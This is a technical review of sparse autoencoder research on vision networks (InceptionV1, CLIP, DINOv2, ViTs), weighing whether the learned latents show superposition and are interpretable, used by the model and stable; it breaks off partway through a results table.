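Gorton originally trained on single branches because it seemed likely that each feature would stay in the branch with the most suitable filter size. But in a later experiment on the whole of layer 3b, many latents seemed to be spread across branches. None lay entirely in the 5×5 branch. The most concentrated had about 80 percent of its positive weight there, and others had almost none.

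An SAE trained on one branch may therefore recover only part of a feature. If two features use the same channels in that branch and different ones elsewhere, the SAE cannot distinguish them. The curve results are probably among the least affected, because curve latents were disproportionately common among the latents concentrated in the 5×5 branch. Some latents in preliminary SAEs for layers 4e and 5b were also concentrated in that branch, though most in 5b were spread more across branches.

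Bozoukov therefore trained on whole layers, from 4a to 4e, using TopK SAEs with 16 latents per channel. Bozoukov took the ten vectors with the largest norms from each ImageNet image, favoring positions with large activations even more strongly than Gorton did. The encoder and decoder shared weights, which was meant to reduce the number of dead latents.

In 4a, the latents that relied most on the 5×5 branch detected complex geometric shapes. In 4b, they detected animals facing a particular way or standing on one side of the picture. By 4d and 4e, they seemed to be specific to species. Color latents in 4d relied heavily on the 1×1 branch instead.

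Some of this specialization may be weaker than it looks. Bozoukov describes a 4c latent for animals near the bottom of the image as specialized in the 5×5 branch because about 40 percent of its norm lies there. That branch has 64 of the layer's 512 channels. If the norm is Euclidean, a direction spread evenly over the whole layer would have √(64/512), or about 35 percent, of its norm in the branch.

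Bozoukov also traced a path through three layers. Latents for left-facing and right-facing animals in 4b lead to the animal latent in 4c, which leads to latents for fluffy white fur and dogs' legs in 4d. To find such links, Bozoukov removed the activation vector most closely related to a latent, found the vector in the next layer that changed most, and looked for the latent most similar to that vector. This begins to test whether the network uses these directions, but removing a whole vector also removes every other feature at that position. Subtracting only the latent's contribution would be a cleaner test.

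According to Bozoukov, Gorton's follow-up work found interpretable latents in mixed units of layer 5b and a circuit connecting 5a to 5b. This suggests that 5b, the last layer, contained meaningful directions even when its units looked incoherent. That is consistent with superposition, but also with features that don't line up with the layer's 1,024 channels.

Neither Gorton's curve study nor Bozoukov's paper reports variance explained or how much accuracy the network keeps when reconstructed activations replace the originals, so it is hard to tell how much the latents explain of what these layers do. A dictionary could contain many clear curve and animal detectors and still leave everything that is hard to describe sparsely in its reconstruction error.

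### Other convolutional networks

Cammarata found almost all the last-layer units of a ConvNeXt-style network easy to interpret without an SAE. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained a ConvNeXt to classify photographs of aircraft, then trained an SAE on the vectors from its final stage. Several of the SAE's latents corresponded to recognizable aircraft parts and visual patterns.

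Sharma tested a selection of the latents in two ways, by blurring the relevant patches of the image and by suppressing the latents. Both tests measured changes in the network's class scores and confidence. Suppressing a latent is a more direct test of whether the network uses the latent's direction, because blurring a patch removes all its visual detail at once. The results suggest that some latents are relevant to particular classes.

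Some latents were still polysemantic, and it was hard to tell where in the image they responded. The location was unclear partly because ConvNeXt's final stage has only a 7 by 7 grid for 224-pixel images, and each position draws on a large part of the image. The polysemantic latents could come from a dictionary that was too small or badly trained, so they don't show that the network itself mixes those concepts.

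Sharma's result also doesn't contradict Cammarata's, because the output of a ConvNeXt stage is a residual stream, where an SAE may be useful even if the hidden units are clean.

Another approach is to make the network sparse from the start. *Insights on Galaxy Evolution from Interpretable Sparse Feature Networks* (2025) builds sparse dictionary learning into a convolutional network for astronomy, on the grounds that a two-layer SAE may be too simple to summarize a deep network's activations accurately. The resulting model could be easier to understand, but it is poor evidence about superposition in ordinary networks because its design encourages sparse features.

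### Are the latents broader than the units?

Cammarata objects to SAEs because researchers usually start with a list of features they expect to exist, build increasingly sophisticated methods to extract them, and ignore the network's own units. If those units are already understandable, a second network adds a new source of error for little benefit. Gorton's study is less open to this criticism than most because it compares latents with known units throughout.

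Gao reports that Cammarata found SAE latents to be several times broader in their responses than the original units, although SAEs are meant to produce latents with narrower responses. Gao also suggests that the features SAEs seemed to uncover may be artifacts of the method.

Gao mentions this directly after the experiment that cut layer 3b to ten channels, but does not say which SAE Cammarata tested, how large it was, or how Cammarata measured breadth. One possible measure is the share of positions at which a latent is active, which averages L0 divided by the number of latents. For Bozoukov's SAE on a 512-channel layer, this is 32 out of 8,192, or 0.4 percent. Even if nine-tenths of the latents were dead, the rest would average about 4 percent, well below the 10 percent for a typical curve unit in layer 3b. By this measure, such latents would probably be narrower than units.

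Breadth could instead mean the variety of things that activate a latent. A latent that is very rarely active may still respond to both clocks and cauliflower, so variety and frequency of activation can easily differ. For curves, the most natural measure is the range of angles that a detector responds to. Gorton's tests covered this, and some of the latents closely matched known units, which is hard to reconcile with a several-fold difference in breadth. But those were selected examples from one family, and curve units are already unusually clean.

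The size of the dictionary also affects the comparison. An SAE with few latents needs broader latents to cover the same images, much as Cammarata's small networks used one unit for many kinds of car. A fair test would use SAEs of several sizes on the same layer and sample images from the whole range of activation. Gorton sampled this way for individual latents, taking random images from ten equal intervals between zero and the maximum activation. Raters could judge images for units and latents together, without knowing which were which.

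If Cammarata's claim held up in such a test, it would be a good reason to study units instead of SAE latents in that layer. It would be weaker evidence against superposition, because an SAE can fail to separate features that are in superposition.

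## Dictionary learning on vision transformers

Most SAEs for vision transformers are trained on the residual stream instead of a layer of units. In InceptionV1, Gorton could compare a curve latent with the curve units in the same layer, but the residual stream has only coordinates, which should look mixed with or without superposition. A latent that is clearer than a coordinate is therefore much weaker evidence of superposition than a latent that is clearer than a hidden neuron in an MLP block.

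Researchers have used these SAEs to argue that latents are easier to interpret than units, that changing latents affects the model's output, and that there are more latents than dimensions. Only the last claim is directly about superposition, and having more latents than dimensions is weak evidence of it unless the extra latents are interpretable or used by the model.

### Class tokens and patch tokens

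An SAE can be trained on a transformer's patch tokens, its class token or both. One of the first SAEs for a vision transformer was trained in 2024 on the class token from a late layer of CLIP's large model. It had latents for France, taxidermy and animals eating other animals. On average, 26 latents were active per image, and they explained 86 percent of the variance. By that layer the class token summarizes the whole image, which makes it a good place to look for such abstract properties. However, its latents can't show where in the image a property appears.

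Patch tokens give more local features, at least in early layers. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on every kind of token in the residual streams of three models: CLIP, DINOv2 (which learns without labels), and a ViT trained on labels. In the first layer of the labeled ViT, one latent detects L-shaped corners when they are well aligned with the patch grid, but not when they are split across several patches. A latent in layer 5 responds to the foreheads of many different animals. By then, attention has moved information between tokens, so a late patch token can represent things outside its own patch.

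The choice of token also affects how many latents an SAE needs. In *Prisma*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) released more than 80 SAEs for the base-size CLIP and DINO models, including separate ones for class and patch tokens. Each SAE has 49,152 latents for a residual stream with 768 dimensions. The standard class-token SAEs used less than 5 percent of their latents in CLIP's first four layers and nearly all of them in the last two. This makes sense because the class token starts out identical for every image and gathers information gradually, so it holds little for an SAE to describe in early layers.

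SAE results also vary with a patch's position in the image. *CLIP-Scope?*, a project that trained eight SAEs with 65,536 latents each, found that patches near the edge of the image were easier to reconstruct than those in the middle. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) found that central patches activated more latents. This is probably because photographs tend to have their subjects in the middle.

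Some latents represent nothing but position. To find them, Kim and colleagues measured how much a latent's activity reveals about where a patch is:

I = (1/T) Σ [fₚ log(fₚ/f) + (1 − fₚ) log((1 − fₚ)/(1 − f))]

Here T is the number of patches, fₚ is how often the latent is active at position p, and f is how often it is active overall. A latent that is active equally often at every position scores 0. One that is always active in a single column of a 14-by-14 grid and never elsewhere scores about 0.26. Kim and colleagues counted any latent scoring above 0.05 as a position detector.

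In early layers, position latents respond to particular rows, columns or patches, and together they cover the whole image. The model adds a position vector to every patch token and uses that information later, so these latents are not errors. In one example, they help to activate a latent for the left side of an object. But their number is a poor guide to how many features the model represents, because an SAE can divide a position's two coordinates among dozens of latents, just as it can divide the angle of a curve.

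### How sparse the codes are

The *Prisma* SAEs show how misleading good reconstruction can be. In the table below, "loss recovered" is 100 percent if replacing the activations with their reconstruction leaves the model's loss unchanged, and 0 percent if it raises the loss as much as replacing them with zeros does.

| Model and layer | Tokens | Type of SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Loss recovered |
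|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, layer 6 | Patch | ReLU | 1,007 | 99% | 100% |
| CLIP, layer 10 | Patch | ReLU | 89 | 72% | 98.9% |
| CLIP, layer 6 | Class | ReLU | 424 | 92% | 100% |
| CLIP, layer 11 | Class | ReLU | 386 | 65% | 84.2% |
| CLIP, layer 11 | Class | TopK | 64 | 84% | 103.0% |
| DINO, layer 1 | Both | ReLU | 549 | 95% | 97.9% |
| DINO, layer 7 | Both | ReLU | 1,086 | 98% | 100.3% |

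The first SAE reconstructs patch tokens almost perfectly, but it uses about 1,000 active latents to describe a vector of 768 numbers, so its code isn't sparse in any useful sense. Its sparsity penalty had a weight of only 0.00000001, so training barely penalized it for using many latents. The SAE for layer 10 had a much larger penalty and uses only 89 latents at a time, but it leaves 28 percent of the variance unexplained.

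Joseph and colleagues suggest several reasons why vision SAEs need so many active latents. Images may contain more information than text, and this version of CLIP divides an image into only 49 patches, so each patch has a lot to represent. Training methods borrowed from language models may also not suit images. The two SAEs for the class token in layer 11 support this last explanation. The TopK version explained more variance than the ReLU version with a sixth as many active latents, which means that much of the ReLU version's high L0 came from the SAE rather than from CLIP.

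Averages can also hide latents that are active nearly all the time. In the middle layers, Kim and colleagues found that latents tend to divide into two groups, one active often and the other only occasionally. The frequently active latents had higher average activations, so they may be important, but it is hard to name a property that so many patches share.

The loss figures for CLIP are even less informative than they look. CLIP's original loss was 6.762, and replacing its activations with zeros raised this to about 6.908, which is the loss from guessing among 1,000 classes. CLIP classifies images far better than a loss of 6.762 suggests. The loss calculation probably left out the large factor by which CLIP normally multiplies its similarity scores. Without that factor, the loss mainly reflects how similar an image is to its correct label compared with the average label, and depends little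 on whether a similar label now scores higher than the correct one.

The patch SAE for CLIP's last layer scores 100 percent, which shows another problem. CLIP uses only the class token after that layer, so replacing the patch tokens with arbitrary values would not change its output.

DINO gives a better test because its loss ranges from about 1.89 to more than 7. Even with DINO, some reconstructions slightly lowered the loss. Joseph and colleagues suggest that the SAE may remove noise. For CLIP, at least, the lower loss may instead reflect a difference in training data, since the SAE learned only from ImageNet and CLIP learned from a much broader set of images. Discarding whatever does not vary in ImageNet could improve classification on ImageNet but harm it on other datasets.

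### Finding and testing one latent

Latent 2371 in layer 9 of the labeled ViT illustrates how researchers go from a dictionary to a tested feature. Kim and colleagues collected the residual-stream vectors at layer 9 for ImageNet images and trained a TopK SAE on them. They then displayed the images, patches and class labels that most activated the latent. The patches are useful because an early latent may respond to only a small part of an image. They labeled this latent "graffiti".

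They next asked which latents led the model to classify a picture as a freight car. To estimate how much latent u matters through a latent d in the next layer, they calculated

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′)

where m is the score for the class, compared with the average class, and u′ is the latent's median activation. Suppose the graffiti latent is 3 above its median. If raising it by 1 would raise a freight-car latent by 0.5, and raising that latent by 1 would raise the class score by 2, the importance is 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3. Working backwards from the last layer, Kim and colleagues kept the three most important latents at each step. The freight-car latent in layer 10 drew on latents for containers, wheels and graffiti.

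Graffiti is common on freight cars but doesn't define them, so the final step was to remove the graffiti latent and test whether the model stopped relying on graffiti. Kim and colleagues did this for seven classes, removing one latent for each, such as bird feeders for hummingbirds and water jets for fireboats. The model's score for separating images of the class from images that contained only the misleading object rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect. ImageNet accuracy fell only slightly, from 84.9 to 84.8 percent.

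This is strong evidence that the model uses these directions. Each latent came from studying a single image, yet removing it helped across the class. The result was also close to the 0.917 from a method that analyzes all the training images for each class. A useful control would be to remove other latents that are equally important to the class, such as the one for wheels. If the label "graffiti" is right, removing those latents should not produce the same improvement.

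### Letting a language model describe the latent

A person can't label tens of thousands of latents this way, so the usual shortcut is to show a language model the images that most activate a latent and ask what they have in common. This can fail in the same way as human labeling. If a latent responds to branches and most of its top images also contain birds, the model may well describe it as a bird latent.

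Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, avoid using photographs. They work with vision-language models, in which a vision transformer encodes the image and a language model reads the result. For each latent, they:

1. give the encoder a blank white image;
2. add the latent's direction to the residual stream at every position, x′ = x + αdᵢ, where α sets the strength;
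3. let the rest of the encoder run as usual;
4. ask the language model to describe the highlighted element in one sentence.

To test the description, they generate pictures from it and check whether those pictures activate the latent more than random photographs do. One of their measures, AUROC, is the probability that a generated picture activates the latent more than a random photograph does, so chance level is 0.5.

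On a middle layer of the encoder in Gemma 3, a vision-language model, descriptions produced by steering scored 0.675. Descriptions based on the top five photographs scored 0.723 or 0.791, depending on how the active area was marked. Steering while showing the model those photographs scored up to 0.838. In a separate test on 1,000 latents, steering with the real directions scored 0.691 and steering with random directions of the same length scored 0.439, so the descriptions depend on the latent's direction and not just on the prompt.

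Steering was most useful for backgrounds. Ferrando and colleagues examined the 300 latents for which the two methods differed most in how well their descriptions matched the active area. With one way of marking the photographs, the photograph method described an animal in 48 percent of cases where steering had correctly identified a background. For example, steering linked one latent to intertwined branches with berries, but the photograph method described it as "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms". The mistake is probably much rarer overall, because these latents were chosen for large differences between the methods. It resembles the error that Cammarata alleges in the original reading of 4e:55.

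Steering could also give a weak latent a confident description that has nothing to do with it. When Ferrando and colleagues gave the largest Gemma model a blank image without steering, it described a bird in flight, while the two smaller models correctly described a white image. Larger language models still gave better descriptions on average.

*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) raises the more general concern that describing latents by steering relies on the representation the vision model shares with the language model. A latent for an unusual texture may have no good description in words, and the language model may describe the nearest thing that does. The paper interprets latents through image reconstruction instead.

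Top photographs show what activates a latent, while steering shows how its direction affects later layers. A latent could respond to branches but push the output toward birds if the model uses branches as evidence of birds. Agreement between the two descriptions is reassuring, and Ferrando and colleagues found that photograph-based descriptions scored higher when they resembled the steering-based ones.

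### Are latents easier to interpret than units?

The best evidence that latents are easier to interpret than neurons comes from blind ratings. Kim and colleagues sampled 640 latents and "raw neurons" per layer and mixed their displays together. Without knowing which were which, they rated whether each was interpretable, and so did sixteen students with no specialized knowledge of the field. Both groups rated latents as significantly more interpretable in every layer.

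The paper compares the latents with neurons, but its circuits replace the residual stream with either latents or neurons, so these neurons appear to be coordinates of the stream. If so, we would expect the neurons to do worse than the latents even in a model without superposition.

A more relevant comparison is between the latents of the 2024 class-token SAE and the hidden neurons in the MLP blocks. The neurons all seemed to combine three or four unrelated things and were much less interpretable than the latents. But this was one researcher's impression of the images that activated each neuron most, the same kind of evidence that is disputed in the case of 4e:55. A blind test comparing latents with hidden neurons would be much better evidence.

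An automatic score makes it possible to compare many more latents. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measure how similar a latent's images are to each other, giving more weight to images that activate it strongly:

MS = Σ aₙaₘ s(xₙ, xₘ) / Σ aₙaₘ

The sums cover all pairs of different images, aₙ is the latent's activation on image n after rescaling, and s is the similarity between two images. Suppose images of the same object have a similarity of 0.8 and images of different objects 0.2. A latent active only on images of one object then scores 0.8, while one equally active on two objects scores about 0.5, because half of the pairs show different objects.

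The score requires no list of concepts and uses more than the top few images. But like the CLIP distances used to judge PURE's clusters, it could penalize a latent that detects V shapes.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested whether scores like this agree by comparing Pach's score and several others with an automatic test of descriptions. A captioning model describes each part of an image, and a language model uses the captions and a latent's activations to guess what the latent detects. A language model then predicts the latent's activations on ten more images, five of which activate it strongly. A closer match between the predicted and real activations gives a higher score. Chiaburu and colleagues validated this test in a user study.

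They found that the established scores did not correlate with this test or with each other. A high monosemanticity score is therefore weak evidence that people would understand a latent. The finding does not undermine Kim's ratings, which came directly from people.

Stevens, Beattie and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on patch tokens from DINOv3, a newer model that also learns without labels. To check the latents against human labels, they then looked for the single latent that best matched each of 150 classes, such as "person" and "toilet", in a different set of images.

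| Method | L0 | Variance explained | Mean precision of the best match | Classes with a reasonable match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 1 | 38% | 0.03 | 3% |
| PCA | 256 | 65% | 0.09 | 8% |
| Standard SAE | 64 | 54% | 0.31 | 42% |
| Matryoshka SAE | 6.5 | 30% | 0.32 | 45% |

A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries of different sizes together, which encourages its first latents to represent general properties. It explained the least variance but matched the most classes, so good reconstruction does not guarantee recognizable features.

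PCA also chooses new directions in the residual stream, so the SAEs' advantage over it can't come just from replacing a bad set of axes. But the SAEs had many more directions than PCA, which gave them more chances to match a class. K-means had as many clusters as the SAEs had latents, but it assigns each patch to only one of its 16,384 clusters, so no cluster can cover a broad class like "person". A fairer test would give the SAE no more latents than PCA has components.

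Even with the better SAE, more than half of the classes still had no reasonable match. Some of these classes may be spread over several latents, for example one for each part of a car. Conversely, many dog latents in the 2024 SAE mixed several breeds. They were not polysemantic in the usual sense, since "dog" covers everything they responded to. But ImageNet has 118 dog classes, so these latents were too coarse to capture distinctions that matter to the classification.

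Interpretability also varies with depth. Kim and colleagues found the clearest latents in the early and late layers. Many middle-layer latents seemed to represent things that take effort to recognize, such as the space between two objects or a vanishing point. *CLIP-Scope?* similarly reports, as a preliminary finding, that a late layer, layer 20, seemed the most monosemantic. Joseph and colleagues still found some polysemantic latents in TopK SAEs with 64 or 128 active latents.

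### What happens when researchers change a latent

If a latent activates on a coherent set of images, that does not show that the model uses it. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats each latent as a hypothesis that researchers should test by changing the latent, and Sharma makes the same point in the aircraft study.

Joseph and colleagues measured this systematically in CLIP. They set a latent to a high value at every token and recorded how the model's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. A latent's "steerability" is the sum of the squared changes. A latent that splits all the probability equally among n words scores about 1/n, so a perfect score means all of it moves to one word.

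Of 12,000 latents tested from CLIP's last layer, 1,322 (11 percent) were steerable, and about 100 of those were perfectly steerable. A latent counted as steerable if it scored above 0.10, which means it concentrated the probability on fewer than about ten words. One of the strongest moved the output toward "dragon". The latents below the threshold had little effect or spread the probability over many words, sometimes thousands.

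A latent that fails to steer the model may still be useful. Joseph and colleagues point out that it might work only together with other latents, or represent something that the vocabulary has no word for. Successful steering also does not prove that a latent is monosemantic, because one that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally would score 0.5 and pass easily.

The last layer is also an odd place to test whether the model uses a latent. Little more than a linear projection separates it from CLIP's output, so steering there mostly shows which words the latent's direction is already close to, and almost nothing about how other layers respond to that direction.

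Joseph and colleagues found that about the same share of neurons and latents were steerable, but the latents reached many more concepts. In a sample of a quarter of each, latents reached about 550 of the 5,000 words and neurons about 50. If the neurons were the stream's 768 coordinates, the sample contained 192 of them and yielded about one concept for every four neurons, compared with one for every 22 latents. In that case, the latents reached more concepts because there were more of them, although each was less likely than a neuron to add a new one.

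The practical tests are better evidence that CLIP uses its latents, because the best results came from the middle layers. Suppressing selected latents helped CLIP classify gender without relying on blond hair and recognize birds without relying on the background. It also protected CLIP from typographic attacks, in which writing "tiger" on a picture can make the model classify it as a tiger.

Kim and colleagues extended the evidence to connections between latents by building circuits. They kept only the most important latents in each layer and measured how much of the original class score remained. Averaged over circuits of different sizes, the latents preserved 94 percent of the score for the ViT trained with labels, 85 percent for DINOv2 and 82 percent for CLIP. The same method with neurons preserved 61, 43 and 32 percent. A few latents therefore preserve much more of the class score than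 a few neurons do, although the latent circuits can also include the SAE's reconstruction error.

They also removed the selected latents from one layer and found that the selected latents in later layers fell by about 54 percent on average, compared with 31 to 36 percent for random circuits. In one case, latents for contrast led to a line detector and then to curve detectors, much like the circuits in InceptionV1. These results show that the model uses the latents' directions, but a model with room for every feature would produce the same results.

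Olson and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, found that latents can help detect images unlike those in the training data. This shows that the latents contain useful information, but it is weaker evidence about the model than some other uses of latents provide, because an outside detector could use the information even if the model never does.

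*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) describes a method that steers CLIP without labels, strengthening all of an image's active SAE latents to help CLIP classify it. Steering can make the classification worse when the SAE reconstructs a new kind of image badly, because its latents become unreliable. The method therefore switches steering off when the reconstruction error is too high.

### Are there more latents than dimensions?

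The size of a dictionary is not evidence of superposition, because researchers choose it. Counting only active latents does not help much. In the 2024 SAE, no latents were dead, but most belonged to a group that fired very rarely, on apparently random images. Their encoder directions were nearly the same, so thousands of live latents amounted to a single direction. In a smaller version with 16,384 latents, one image activated 6,458 at once.

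Kim and colleagues labeled 6,600 latents in total, but they did not count more interpretable features than dimensions in any one layer. The total comes from 33 dictionaries, one for each layer of three models. They labeled only 200 latents per layer, while each layer's residual stream has 768 dimensions. A layer could have more interpretable latents than the 200 they labeled.

Joseph's steering results come closer, since 1,322 steerable latents is more than 768. But many of them promoted the same words, so the latents in that sample covered only about 550 concepts. Testing the rest of the dictionary might take the number past 768. Even then, the result would be hard to interpret, because CLIP compares an image's vector with a separate vector for each word, and there can be far more words than dimensions. Pushing the image's vector toward any word's vector should make that word more likely,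 even if the vision model had never represented the words as separate features.

Ferrando and colleagues report the largest count of interpretable latents for a single layer. Of 7,690 live latents in the middle layer of Gemma 3's encoder, about 5,000 had a description that matched the active parts of images reasonably well and could be used to generate images that activated the latent. The encoder's residual stream has only 1,152 dimensions. Random directions did far worse on both measures, so few of these latents are likely to have met both criteria by chance.

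Some of those 5,000 latents are probably near-duplicates, and others may each cover part of a continuous property such as position or angle. Ferrando and colleagues tested the latents one at a time, but superposition requires the encoder to distinguish them when several are active together. A direct test would activate a few unrelated latents at once and check whether later layers still respond to each of them, and how often those layers respond to latents that are inactive.

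## Whether learned dictionaries prove superposition

Researchers choose the size of an SAE's dictionary, so 32,000 latents for a 768-dimensional residual stream are evidence of superposition only if the model represents about that many separate features. If it does, later layers should distinguish the latents when several are active, a second SAE should find roughly the same ones, and they should depend on what the model has learned. The number of separate features found should also eventually stop rising as the dictionary grows.

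Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels, from a feature's presence in a layer to an explanation of what the network computes with it. Reading a feature out of a layer supports only a claim near the bottom of this scale. Claims near the top require changing the feature and measuring how the network's behavior changes.

### How far apart 32,000 directions can be

The coherence of a dictionary is the largest overlap between any two of its directions, ignoring sign:

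μ = max |dᵢ · dⱼ|, for i ≠ j

A dictionary with low coherence has little interference between any two latents, but N directions in d dimensions can't all have arbitrarily small overlaps. If we square the dot products of all N² pairs, counting each direction's product with itself, the total is at least N²/d. The self-products contribute exactly N, so the other N(N − 1) pairs contribute at least N²/d − N. Dividing gives their average, and the largest overlap can't be smaller than the square root of the average:

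μ ≥ √((N − d) / (d(N − 1)))

The Welch bound is a lower limit on the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions in a set. For 32,000 directions in 768 dimensions, it is about 0.036. However many directions there are, the bound never exceeds 1/√768, or about 0.036, although in very large sets the largest similarity must be higher than the bound.

Random directions in 768 dimensions come close to this on average, with a typical overlap that is also about 0.036. The largest overlap among the half a billion pairs is around 0.2. If eight latents are active at strength 1, the false signal on an inactive latent is typically about √8 × 0.036, or 0.1.

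In principle, there are also enough dimensions to recover the features. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard result from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If at most k of n features are active, a random arrangement needs a number of dimensions proportional to k ln(n/k). For 8 active features out of 32,000, this expression is about 66.

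A large dictionary of nearly orthogonal directions is therefore possible. Finding one would not show that a model has learned 32,000 features, because random directions are also nearly orthogonal.

### The geometry of a DINOv2 dictionary

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, compared a trained dictionary with random directions and with an arrangement optimized to keep overlaps small. They used the base-size DINOv2, which produces 261 tokens per image: 256 patch tokens, the class token and four register tokens, which are extra vectors that correspond to no patch. They built the dictionary in four steps:

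1. They collected tokens from 1.4 million ImageNet images and used k-means to summarize them as 128,000 cluster averages.
2. They required each latent's direction to be a weighted average of these cluster averages, with no negative weights. The set of all such averages is called the convex hull.
3. They trained 32,000 latents, with 8 active per token.
4. They checked the reconstruction, which explained more than 88 percent of the variance.

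In the conference version of the paper, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) specify a relaxed form of this SAE that lets directions lie slightly outside the hull.

Most pairs of directions were nearly perpendicular, but many more pairs had large overlaps than in either baseline. Many directions were also crowded into a few dimensions of the space, while other dimensions were hardly used.

Some of the crowding seems to come from families of similar latents. The researchers calculated how much each latent contributed to linear readouts for several tasks. The 50 latents that contributed most to segmentation (outlining objects) all responded to boundaries, and their directions formed a tight cluster. These may be 50 separate features or, as with the curve latents in InceptionV1, samples from a few continuous properties, such as the angle and sharpness of an edge.

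If the overlaps came from packing unrelated features together, latents that are often active together should overlap least, because interference between them does the most damage. Fel and colleagues instead found a weak positive correlation of 0.28 between how often two latents are active together and how similar their directions are. This counts slightly against packing as the main cause of the overlaps. However, the researchers note that the correlation may come from the method, since any dictionary that reconstructs activations by adding up directions might show one.

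They also found pairs of latents with nearly opposite directions, such as latents for white and black shirts, and for vertical and horizontal lines, and treated these pairs as a departure from ideal packing. But the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues also learned opposite pairs when they stored four features in two dimensions. Because latents can't be negative, an SAE needs two of them to represent a single property with two signs, such as left versus right. An opposite pair could therefore be two features that share a dimension or one feature that uses both directions along it.

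Three of the latents were not sparse. They were active throughout the dataset and showed whether a token was on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. Features this common can't easily share dimensions, so the model probably needs to reserve some dimensions for position.

A latent's active patches can also be misleading. For several animal classes, one of the three most important latents was active everywhere except on the animal, but masking the animal made the activation disappear. Someone counting features by looking at active patches would have mistaken this latent for a background detector.

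### How much the convex hull matters

Requiring dictionary directions to be averages of real activations can make them overlap even when the underlying features don't. Suppose features A, B and C are at right angles, and every token contains either A and C or B and C. Averages of these activations can be A + C, B + C or a mix of the two, but never A, B or C alone. A dictionary with the directions A + C and B + C reconstructs every token perfectly, yet those two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

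This effect can be large. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by many of the same researchers, introduced the hull constraint and compared SAEs with and without it on DINOv2, using 2,000 latents. The lowest possible coherence for a dictionary of that size is about 0.03. An ordinary TopK SAE had a coherence of 0.728, and adding the relaxed hull constraint raised it to 0.973.

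The constraint had an even larger effect on how evenly the directions were spread. Stable rank measures this by dividing the total squared length of the directions by the part along the most heavily used axis. It fell from 141.6 to 5.9, so about 17 percent of the total lay along a single axis, compared with less than 1 percent in the ordinary SAE.

The constraint probably accounts for much, but not all, of the crowding in *Into the Rabbit Hull*. The ordinary SAE was already far more coherent than it had to be, and its stable rank of 141.6 was well below the maximum of 768. Coherence is also very sensitive, since two near-duplicate latents are enough to bring it close to 1.

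Random directions don't have to lie in the hull, so using them as the baseline makes it hard to separate the constraint's effect from DINOv2's geometry. A better baseline would be random averages of the same 128,000 cluster averages. If these overlapped as much as the trained directions do, the overlaps would be weak evidence about DINOv2's features. Fel and colleagues suggest a further explanation, that an SAE places more latents where the activations vary most because this reduces its reconstruction error.

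### Archetypes instead of directions

The uneven geometry led Fel and colleagues to propose the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis. On this view, a token is a sum of several mixtures, each drawn from its own group of reference points, called archetypes. One group might contain animals, another colors and another textures, so a token on a brown rabbit would be mostly "rabbit" in the first group, mostly "brown" in the second and mostly "fluffy" in the third. In symbols,

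x = Σ_g Σ_j w_gj a_gj, with w_gj ≥ 0 and Σ_j w_gj = 1 for every active group g

where a_gj is an archetype and w_gj is its weight. Only a few groups are active at once. The name comes from the Minkowski sum, the set of all points obtained by adding one point from each of several sets.

Attention does produce sums of this kind, because each head outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens, with positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer adds these outputs. But the vectors differ from image to image, whereas the hypothesis describes a fixed set of archetypes for the whole layer. The residual stream also contains the output of the MLP blocks, which the argument doesn't cover.

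Fel and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence, which they describe as compatible with the hypothesis and not as proof.

The straight line between two tokens quickly leaves the region where real tokens lie, while a path through neighboring tokens stays close to it. This is weak support for the hypothesis, because a path made of real tokens has to stay close to real tokens. A Minkowski sum of convex sets is also convex, so the straight line should stay inside it. The result fits the hypothesis only if different tokens use different groups or real tokens leave much of the allowed region empty.

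They also reconstructed each image's tokens as mixtures of about ten archetypes, and did so as well as or better than the SAE. However, the archetypes were specific to each image, while the SAE used one dictionary for all images. Mixtures of ten points lie in a space of at most nine dimensions, so PCA with nine components per image would do at least as well. The archetypes could have succeeded mostly because the tokens of one image vary in few dimensions. Still, it is notable that so few archetypes can roughly enclose the tokens.

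The archetypes fell into groups that tended to be active together, but the 32,000 SAE latents showed no clear groups of this kind.

If the hypothesis is right, it changes what a feature is, but a model could still need superposition. Take the three directions in two dimensions, 120 degrees apart, that Elhage and colleagues' toy networks would use for three sparse features. If their weights must add up to 1, a linear readout recovers each weight exactly, even when all three are active:

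w₁ = (2(x · d₁) + 1) / 3

Because the weights must add up to 1, there is one fewer unknown, so three archetypes need only two dimensions. Each group saves one dimension, so the total saving is greatest when every group is a pair. Even then, 768 dimensions can hold at most 1,536 archetypes without interference if all the groups are active. A model with tens of thousands of archetypes would still have to rely on most of them being absent.

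The hypothesis would make dictionaries much worse evidence for any particular number of features. Fel and colleagues show that different sets of archetypes can generate exactly the same set of activations. Researchers could not determine which set the model used from an SAE trained on one layer's activations, and would also need to look at attention weights and earlier layers.

### Do two training runs find the same latents?

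If a model has a fixed set of features and an SAE recovers them, retraining the SAE with a different random seed should give much the same dictionary. Fel and colleagues tested this in *Archetypal SAE* by pairing the directions in two dictionaries one to one, choosing the pairs to maximize their average cosine similarity. They call this average the stability of the dictionary. Identical dictionaries score 1, and random ones with 2,000 directions would score roughly 0.1.

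The table shows DINOv2 results averaged over four runs that differed only in seed. Semi-NMF and convex NMF are older methods related to non-negative matrix factorization. A JumpReLU SAE sets latents below a threshold to zero.

| Method | Variance explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 84% | 0.710 |
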